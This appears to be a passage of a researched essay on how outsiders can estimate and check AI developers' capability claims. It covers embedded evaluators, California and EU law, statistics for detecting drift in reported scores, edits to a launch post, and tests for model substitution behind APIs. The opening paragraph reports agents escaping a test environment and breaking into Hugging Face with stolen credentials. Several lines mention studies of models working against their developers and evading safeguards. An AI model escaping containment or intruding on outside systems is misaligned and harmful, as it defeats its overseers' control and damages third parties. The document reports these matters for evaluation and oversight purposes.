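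Incidents can still reveal something about internal models. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that the attack used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Developers usually select what they demonstrate, but this was in effect a demonstration that OpenAI didn't choose to give. It shows what the models could do together at least once, though not which of them did the difficult parts.

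### Indirect signs

Outsiders who can't test a model sometimes look for signs that a company must have a better one.

Computing capacity limits how large a model a company can train and how many copies it can run. It doesn't show how the company divides that capacity between research and customers, or whether the research works. Companies have reason to exaggerate planned capacity, because large plans attract investors, but data centres already in operation are harder to exaggerate.

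Revenue mostly reflects what customers pay for released products, so it is weak evidence of what a developer's internal models can do. It also rises with prices and marketing. A company that wants to raise money can make its revenue look better by multiplying a good month by twelve and presenting the result as an annual figure.

Employees' statements are worth considering because they may have used the internal models. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see "a meaningful risk" that rapid progress will lead to an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". But this is a forecast, and outsiders can't tell which results it is based on. Employees who own shares also benefit if people think the company is ahead, and those with bad news may have to keep it confidential.

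The signs that seem most direct are companies' figures for how much work their own models do. Delaney and Acharya reported in 2025 that AI wrote over 25% of Google's new code. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. These figures don't show how much faster the research went, because a model can write a lot of routine code without removing the slowest step.

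Anthropic also said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Suppose the 26% is a share of the time the work used to take, Claude now does its part instantly, and nothing else changes. Research would go 1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. If the index also rose 1.35 times as fast, a four-month delay would hide about 7 points instead of 5. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because experiments still wait for computing time.

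Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26%, and outsiders can't repeat them. Such figures are probably the easiest of these signs to inflate, because the company chooses what counts as leading. A high number impresses investors and recruits, and in Anthropic's case it also supports Amodei's argument that the industry should slow down. A company worried about regulation would have an incentive to understate the figure. The rise since February is somewhat better evidence than the 26% itself, if Anthropic used the same method throughout.

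### What access could settle

Testing before release lets outsiders try their own elicitation, so it can show whether a developer's scores are too low. It is less useful for measuring how long the developer has had a capability before showing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers have often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. By then the developer may have been using the model for months and may have a better one.

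An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They could test dated checkpoints to find out when a capability appeared, and compare internal results with published ones. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer. The same approach would suit claims about capability. For example, a developer could claim that no model in internal use scores more than five points above its best public one, and an evaluator could check this without publishing anything about how the models work.

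In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Both companies had begun doing so by December.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) said that a METR team had begun to get "employee-like access" and would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

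OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers work with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, so the work should run until about March 2027. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on 13 November, describes a six-week project, which couldn't finish before late December.

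These projects may reveal little about hidden capability, even once they are finished. They mainly examine whether models work against their developers and whether safeguards would catch models that do. Apollo and METR will see some unreleased models or checkpoints and may learn how capable those are, but they don't aim to rank them against public models.

The terms also limit what evaluators could do about deliberate withholding. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can keep information from Apollo on grounds such as security or intellectual property, and chooses which staff Apollo can interview. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's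 internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's promise. Under the Apollo publication rules he quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which is valuable because readers would at least know there was a gap.

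Employees may be reluctant to talk to outsiders. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn, and that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

### Time and cost

According to Mother Jones, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack initially had two days at OpenAI's offices, and eventually six. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output one investigator said was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Such an investigation can find problems, but it can't give much assurance that it found all of them.

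Good tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder cyber-security benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a benchmark with 50 of them would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, not counting the cost of running models on it. A developer with a large budget can afford much more elicitation than the people checking its work.

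### What the law requires

Companies can change voluntary arrangements, so a legal duty would be a firmer basis for estimates. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) covers catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. One provision, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about such risks. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

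This could deter a developer from denying a dangerous capability that it knows about. It doesn't stop a developer from understating how well an internal model writes software or does mathematics, or from saying nothing about the model, since silence isn't a false statement. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers Of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains that developers must publish a report on a new model when they make it available to a third party, so a purely internal model doesn't need one. Kwon and Casper add that the quarterly summaries are confidential, leave out the underlying test data, and aren't independently checked.

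The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission power to evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them. The act's reach over internal models is uncertain. Kwon and Casper note that it exempts research done before a model goes on the market but counts a company's "own use" as putting a system into service. They found that the EU's rules require detailed capability assessments only for external releases. In Illinois, SB 315 will require audits from 2028, which could give outsiders a regular check on what developers report. The audits' value for estimating hidden capability will depend on whether auditors can see internal models and publish what they find.

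Kwon and Casper point out that under all these rules, a regulator has to know an internal model exists before it can ask about it, and only the company can reliably supply that information. Even a formal demand may not be enough. California's complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

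## How do small distortions build up over successive releases, and how can they be detected?

An error of a point or two hardly matters in judging a single launch, but it matters more in following a developer for years if it recurs with every release. Drift is a change over successive releases in how far a developer's claims depart from independent measurements. Detecting it takes a longer record than most outsiders keep, and during that time the published scores and the model behind the programming interface can both change.

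### Three ways for errors to build up

In this invented example, a developer releases eight models. The model before them scored 50 on a test, and each new one is really 3 points better than the last. The table shows what a reader would believe under three kinds of overstatement.

| Release | True score | Constant overstatement | Growing overstatement | Chained claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 57 | 53.5 | 54 |
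| 2 | 56 | 60 | 57 | 58 |
| 4 | 62 | 66 | 64 | 66 |
| 6 | 68 | 72 | 71 | 74 |
| 8 | 74 | 78 | 78 | 82 |

If a developer overstates every score by a constant 4 points and its models improve by 3 points per release, its claimed scores also rise by 3 points per release. Someone using those claims to forecast the developer's progress would get the trend right, but someone comparing it with an honest rival would overrate the developer by 4 points every time.

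With a growing overstatement, the developer adds half a point to the first score, one point to the second, and so on, which makes progress look about 17% faster than it is. The final claim is 78, the same as with the constant overstatement, so a reader can't tell from the latest release alone which of the two is happening.

In the last column, the developer reports only how much better each model is than the one before, and it claims a gain of 4 points each time when the true gain is 3. A reader who adds up the claims reaches 82, which is eight points too high. Each claim is off by one point, far too little for a check on a 200-question test to detect, but the errors build up when the reader adds the claims together.

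The remedy for chained claims is to test the first and last models on the same questions, which also reduces the effect of chance. If each comparison is an independent test with a standard error of 2.5 points, the sum of eight comparisons has a standard error of 2.5 × √8 ≈ 7.1 points, while one direct comparison has 2.5. An eight-point error would be hard to notice with a standard error of 7.1 points but fairly obvious with one of 2.5. A direct comparison only works if the old model is still available and the test is neither too hard for it nor too easy for the new one.

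### Why more claims from one source don't help

Averaging claims reduces chance error but not a bias that all the claims share. If a developer overstates every score by b, and each score also has a chance error with standard deviation σ, the average of n claims is too high by about b, with a standard error of σ/√n.

Suppose claims overstate the true score by b = 2 points on average, with independent random errors that have a standard deviation of σ = 2.5 points. A single claim has a 95% range of about 5 points either way, which will usually include the true score. Averaging 25 claims narrows the range to about 1 point either way but leaves it centred about 2 points too high, so it will usually miss the true score while making the reader more confident in the estimate.

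Political scientists have the same problem with opinion polls. Jackman (2005), in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, warns that pooling polls with biases in the same direction only raises confidence in a biased estimate. Pooling helps if the biases offset each other. But a developer's scores are likely to be biased in the same direction, because one company chose the prompts, the harness and which tests to publish, so an outsider needs measurements from someone else.

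### Testing a series of gaps

The basic tool is a dated list of reporting gaps for each developer, with the test, its version and both set-ups noted beside each gap. The mean gap shows whether the developer's scores are usually higher than independent ones. The slope, the average change in the gap per release, shows whether the gap is growing. An outsider should test both, because a growing overstatement also raises the mean and can look constant if only the mean is tested.

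No single gap in Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond comparison was significant. Epoch AI did not pool the gaps, but an outsider can. The seven that use a developer's own score average about +1.1 points. The standard error of that mean, calculated from the published standard errors, is √51.2 / 7 ≈ 1.0 points, so the mean is only about one standard error above zero, with a 95% range from −0.9 to +3.1. Six of the seven gaps are positive, but that doesn't establish a consistent difference either, since seven coin tosses give at least six matching results one time in eight.

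This calculation treats the errors as independent, although everyone used the same 198 questions. The seven gaps have a standard deviation of 1.0 point, which is less than independent errors would produce. If we estimate the noise from that spread instead, the standard error falls to 0.4 and the mean gap becomes statistically significant (p of about 0.02).

But Epoch AI used the same prompt and grading in all seven comparisons. If these lowered every score by a point, the results would look the same as if every developer had exaggerated by a point. So we can't tell from these data whether developers overstate their scores.

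Adding one more model can change whether the gap is significant. According to Epoch AI's documentation, Anthropic claimed 65% on this test for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take 3. Including that model raises the mean gap to 2.25 points, or 2.3 standard errors by the first method, which counts as significant. An outsider should therefore decide which releases to include before looking at the gaps.

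More pairs would help, and the number needed is easy to estimate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a mean gap of δ at the usual 5% level, when individual gaps have a standard deviation of σ, the outsider needs about

n = ( (1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ )²

independent pairs. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For a mean gap of 1.5 points, this gives about 22 pairs if σ is 2.5 points and about 43 if it is 3.5. With the spread of about 11 points implied by Donahue's 194 pairs, it would take about 420. Making the two set-ups match is therefore much more useful than collecting extra pairs that don't match.

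Slopes are harder to detect over a short series. With eight releases, one gap per release and σ = 2.5, the slope has a standard error of 2.5/√42 ≈ 0.39 points per release. The overstatement in the example grows by 0.5 points per release, and a test would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 14 releases, or about five independent tests for each of the eight.

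These tests need data from different dates. The matched pairs from SPAR are a snapshot from March 2026, so they give some evidence of the average gap but little of drift.

### Control charts

An outsider who follows a developer continuously also needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. Testing the whole series again after each release produces too many false alarms, because every new test is another chance to be unlucky. Factories have the same problem when they monitor a machine, and one of their solutions is the cumulative-sum control chart, or CUSUM:

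S(t) = max( 0, S(t−1) + r(t) − k )

Here r(t) is the gap for release t, minus the developer's usual gap, divided by the usual standard deviation. The total S starts at zero, and the evaluator raises an alarm when S goes above a limit h. Subtracting the allowance k at each release stops ordinary ups and downs from accumulating. Because S can't go below zero, a run of unusually small gaps doesn't hide a later rise.

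Suppose a developer's gap is usually 1 point, with a standard deviation of 2, and the evaluator uses k = 0.5 and h = 5:

| Release | Gap | r | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 6 | 2.5 | 6.5 (alarm) |

No single gap here is very unusual, so a simpler chart that flags only a gap three standard deviations above normal (7 points) would have missed the change.

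The best allowance is half the shift that the evaluator wants to detect, according to lecture slides by Bourazas (2026), *Statistical Process Control*, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. Tables from the software company SAS give the average number of readings before an alarm:

| True shift, in standard deviations | k = 0.5, h = 5 | k = 0.5, h = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 931 | 118 |
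| 0.5 | 38 | 17 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.7 |

These figures are for a chart that detects only rising gaps. Detecting understatement as well requires a second chart, and with h = 5 the pair gives a false alarm about once every 465 readings. The simpler chart takes about 44 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation, according to JMP, another maker of statistics software.

A factory can take hundreds of readings a day, while an AI developer may release four major models a year. With one gap per release, the chart with h = 5 would need about two and a half years to detect a shift of one standard deviation, and over nine years to detect a shift half that size. The lower limit, h = 3, seems more sensible here. It would detect the larger shift in about 19 months and give a false alarm for each developer about once in 29 years. Someone watching ten developers would get a false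 alarm roughly every three years, which is tolerable if an alarm only prompts a closer look.

Averaging several tests per release is better still. Averaging four tests with independent errors halves the standard deviation, so the same shift becomes twice as large relative to the noise. With k = 1 and h = 2.5, the chart would then detect the shift after about three releases.

The tables also assume that the evaluator knows the developer's usual gap exactly. An estimate from seven earlier gaps has a standard error of nearly 0.4 standard deviations. If the evaluator sets the usual gap half a standard deviation too low, an honest developer looks like one whose gap has risen by that much, and the first false alarm comes after about 38 readings instead of 931. With the few gaps now available, an alarm from such a chart would justify running more tests, but not much else.

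### House effects

Polling offers a more developed way to handle several sources at once. Pollsters differ in how they contact people, word questions and weight the answers, and each firm's methods tend to push its results in a consistent direction. Political scientists call this a house effect. In simple form,

poll result = true support + house effect + chance error

Jackman estimated all three for the 2004 Australian election, using 66 polls and more than 72,000 interviews from five organisations. His model assumes that support on one day is close to support the day before, so a sudden difference between two firms' polls probably comes from their methods. He found large biases in a face-to-face poll and an internet poll, and generally small ones in the three telephone polls.

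Comparing polls with each other shows only how the polling firms differ, so Jackman used the election result to set the true level of support. Before the election, he had assumed that the polls were right on average, but the result showed that they weren't.

An equivalent model for AI would predict an AI model's score from its capability and add a house effect for each developer. But if a developer tests only its own models and nobody else tests them, we could add 3 points to its house effect, subtract 3 points from the capability of all its models, and predict the same scores. We need independent runs on at least some of the models to separate the two. These runs are a weaker reference than an election, because evaluators have house effects of their own and there is no final count to correct them.

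House effects can also change. *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls* (freerangestats.info, 2017) adjusted a model so that one polling firm's bias could shift from the date the firm began including an online sample. An evaluator could do the same when a developer adopts a new harness, so the date of each change is worth recording.

CUSUM charts and house-effect models don't seem to be in established use on AI developers' claims, though someone may have tried them without much notice. The closest equivalents are an average gap per developer on the website LLM Stats and a method for monitoring programming interfaces for sudden changes, both covered below.

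### When the published record changes

All these methods assume that a developer's score doesn't change after publication, but it may. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra that the Internet Archive had saved on 3 September and found that five metrics had changed within hours.

OpenAI first published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, then took it down. It first told Fortune that the cause was a software bug, then that it was an internet outage, and finally that it couldn't disclose the reason but the scores had nothing to do with it. The archive had saved five copies by 3:11 p.m., all with the same hallucination rate for Astra (how often it makes things up). By about 5:20 p.m., when the post was widely visible, the numbers were different. Some had changed again by the time Forlini wrote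 her article the next day.

| Figure | First copy | About 5:20 p.m. | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

For a while, Astra's lead over Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in mathematics doubled from about 10 points to 20. All the FrontierMath figures are consistent with a set of 41 problems, which would mean that Fable 5.1's score fell by four problems and then rose by two. A score of 83% on 41 problems has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so rerunning the test could cause a change of this size, as could using a different set-up or copying the score from another source.

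Astra's score on a programming test also rose, from 57.7% to 57.9%. Other edits made Astra look worse by comparison. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Claude Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%. OpenAI raised the score of its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 5.5% to 11.5% on an internal version of the cyber-security test ExploitBench. It later said it was looking into reversing that change, because the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy.

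OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact checkpoint, harness and run, and that it had made fixes so the numbers would be its best estimate of what the available models can do. Different teams produce the scores and send them to a central team, and OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by late changes, since the checkpoint and settings often shift in the last days before a launch. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious, saying that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers, and that the system card didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test.

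In an earlier change, Astra's reported score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 98.6% in the draft OpenAI sent to journalists to 99.99% in the live post. ARC Prize measured 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at high effort, and the post has a disclaimer that its scores are the best at any effort. OpenAI may simply have switched from the maximum-effort score to the high-effort one.

Of the five metrics that changed, three moved in Astra's favour relative to other models and two moved against it, and OpenAI fully or partly reversed the two largest favourable edits within a day. TNW's conclusion that the pattern of edits "runs mostly one way" therefore seems a little strong. The clearer problem is that OpenAI did not tell readers about the edits or explain them. Chen would like companies to say what changed whenever they revise a score.

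OpenAI already does something like this in the Astra system card, which has a dated list of changes. OpenAI says there that it revised Astra's HealthBench values on 22 September to correct a misconfiguration. Someone tracking a series of gaps can follow a correction like that, but for the launch post they would have needed to save a copy themselves or rely on an archived one. The brief change in Astra's hallucination rate was 2.2 points, larger than the 1.5-point average gap in the sample-size example, so an unlogged edit could easily hide a drift or create one.

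### When the product changes

A company can also change a model after outsiders have tested it, by updating it, altering its hidden instructions, or quantising it (storing its parameters less precisely to save money). An independent score from March may then describe a different system from the one customers use in June, even if the name is the same.

Repeating a benchmark is a poor way to detect that a host is sending some requests to a different model. If 10% of requests go to a cheaper model that scores 20 points lower, the overall score falls by 2 points, less than the standard error on GPQA Diamond. Researchers have therefore developed tests that compare the text a model produces, whether or not its answers are right.

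Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed an early version. The tester sends the same 25 or so prompts to a reference copy of the model and to the interface, about ten times each, and compares the answers position by position. If both are the same model, two answers from different sources should match about as often as two from the same source. The test statistic is

D = (average match within the reference) + (average match within the interface) − 2 × (average match between them)

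The tester then shuffles the answers between the two groups many times to see how large D gets by chance. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected quantised, watermarked and otherwise altered models 77.4% of the time in the median case. It was weak at detecting a mild form of quantisation that stores each parameter in 16 bits.

Gao and colleagues applied this test to 31 commercial interfaces for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the reference weights, when chance alone would have produced one or two. Some were further from the reference than a completely different model would have been. Each check cost less than a dollar, but a difference in text doesn't show whether the altered model is less capable.

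Later methods are cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the letter "x" and asks for one token (a word or piece of a word) in reply. Some interfaces also report the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them over several requests and tests whether the averages have changed.

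On 290 altered versions of five small models, the method scored 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The test by Gao and colleagues scored 0.67, and a short algebra quiz scored 0.88. The ranges for 0.92 and 0.88 overlap, so the method may not be much more accurate than the quiz overall, but it is clearly cheaper. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for the other two.

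Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 interfaces every hour for more than four months. At six of the hosting companies, they found 36 likely changes in about 31 interface-years, or a little more than one per interface per year. These may not be changes to the model, because the method also reacts to new hardware and software. It can also detect a single step of additional training, which would rarely matter to someone estimating capability. The method needs token probabilities, and only 23% of the interfaces they could reach on OpenRouter, a popular gateway to many hosts, returned them.

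*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids that requirement by using prompts for which two replies are almost equally likely, so a tiny change in the model can switch its answer. The paper reports that this method costs a thirtieth as much as alternatives, and describes a trial on 131 interfaces from 34 providers.

Substitution is also harder to detect when a provider uses a weaker model only some of the time. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports better detection than earlier methods when only some of the responses come from a quantised model. *API-TAIL* (2026) adds that honest providers run the same model in many legitimate ways, so a test that flags every difference will wrongly flag some of them. The paper's own test kept false alarms within its target on all 26 ordinary honest interfaces it was tried on, and could detect a 10%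 substitution with a few hundred requests.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test by Gao and colleagues on three unofficial resellers of AI models. At one of them, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. The study warns that passing the test shouldn't count as certification, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

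A more basic limit is that outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra. They can only compare its current outputs with outputs collected earlier from the same interface. This can show whether the product has changed since launch, but not whether it was ever the model in the developer's score table. To use this method, an evaluator has to collect outputs on release day and save a copy of the scores.

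### Tools for keeping the record

Keeping all this by hand is a lot of work, but a few projects could make it easier. The most developed is Evaluation Cards, the June 2026 project by Reuel and colleagues. It standardises model and benchmark names and traces each score to a particular benchmark, subset and scoring rule. It also records whether the developer or someone else reported the score, lists missing settings, and flags conflicting reports.

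This is close to what a list of reporting gaps needs, but the underlying data are limited. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Only 181 groups of results had scores from more than one organisation. If a reasonable test of one developer's mean gap requires 43 pairs, 181 groups would be enough for about four developers, even if every group included a developer's own score.

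The disagreement flag also uses the same 5% threshold for every test, regardless of how many questions it has. If that means five percentage points, two independent runs on 198 questions at a score of 85% could differ by more than the threshold by chance up to one time in six. On MMLU, which has 14,042 test questions, a three-point difference would be far larger than chance would explain, but it would not be flagged. Basing the threshold on each test's standard error would fix most of this. None of the project's four signals tracks a developer's gap over time, so the project would also need to add one that does.

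LLM Stats' *Benchmaxxed AI Models* is a more direct attempt, though it is a web page without outside review. It compares developers' programming scores with other evidence, such as independent benchmarks and user votes, for 49 models. The two correlate at 0.79. It then predicts each model's programming score from the other evidence and averages the differences between actual and predicted scores for each developer, giving an informal house effect. The average is +0.45 for DeepSeek over four models, +0.05 for Anthropic over nine and −0.10 for OpenAI over nine.

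These averages only show how developers compare with one another. The differences from a line fitted through all the models mostly cancel out, so if every developer overstated its scores by five points, the page would show no overstatement. The claims and the other evidence also come from different tests, so a model that is good at fixing bugs but unpopular with voters will look as if its developer exaggerated. With four models, one odd result can determine a developer's average. LLM Stats reasonably describes its figures as "risk signals, not accusations".

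The same page lists models that got worse over the past 30 days. Its baseline is a model's ratings from user votes in its first three weeks, and a later change of one standard deviation counts as significant. If the ratings are normally distributed, a stable model's rating would be at least that far from its average about a third of the time. A CUSUM chart of the same votes would probably work better, and votes arrive often enough for it to detect a change within weeks.

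### Finding the cause of a drift

If a chart raises an alarm and the gap really has grown, the developer may have started to exaggerate, or it may have changed which tests it reports. Suppose its gap is always 1 point on multiple-choice tests and 6 points on tests where the model uses tools, because the developer's harness is better than the evaluator's. If tool-based tests go from 20% of its score table to 80%, the average gap rises from 2 points to 5, even though the gap on each kind of test hasn't changed. Calculating the series separately for each kind of test would show this.

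The evaluator's set-up may have changed instead. To check, the evaluator can rerun one old open-weight model on the same hardware every time a new model comes out. If the old model's score falls too, the set-up has drifted. The evaluator could also ask the developer when it last changed its harness, just as Jackman contacted all five polling organisations to confirm that their methods had stayed the same during the campaign.

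Some changes aren't the developer's decision. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered hidden instructions. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Even if an evaluator rules out all of these, a growing gap is consistent with several motives. A developer that gets better at running its own model can produce exactly the same series of gaps as one that gets better at choosing flattering settings. An evaluator could distinguish the two only from internal records, such as the runs the developer made and the reasons it gave for choosing between them.
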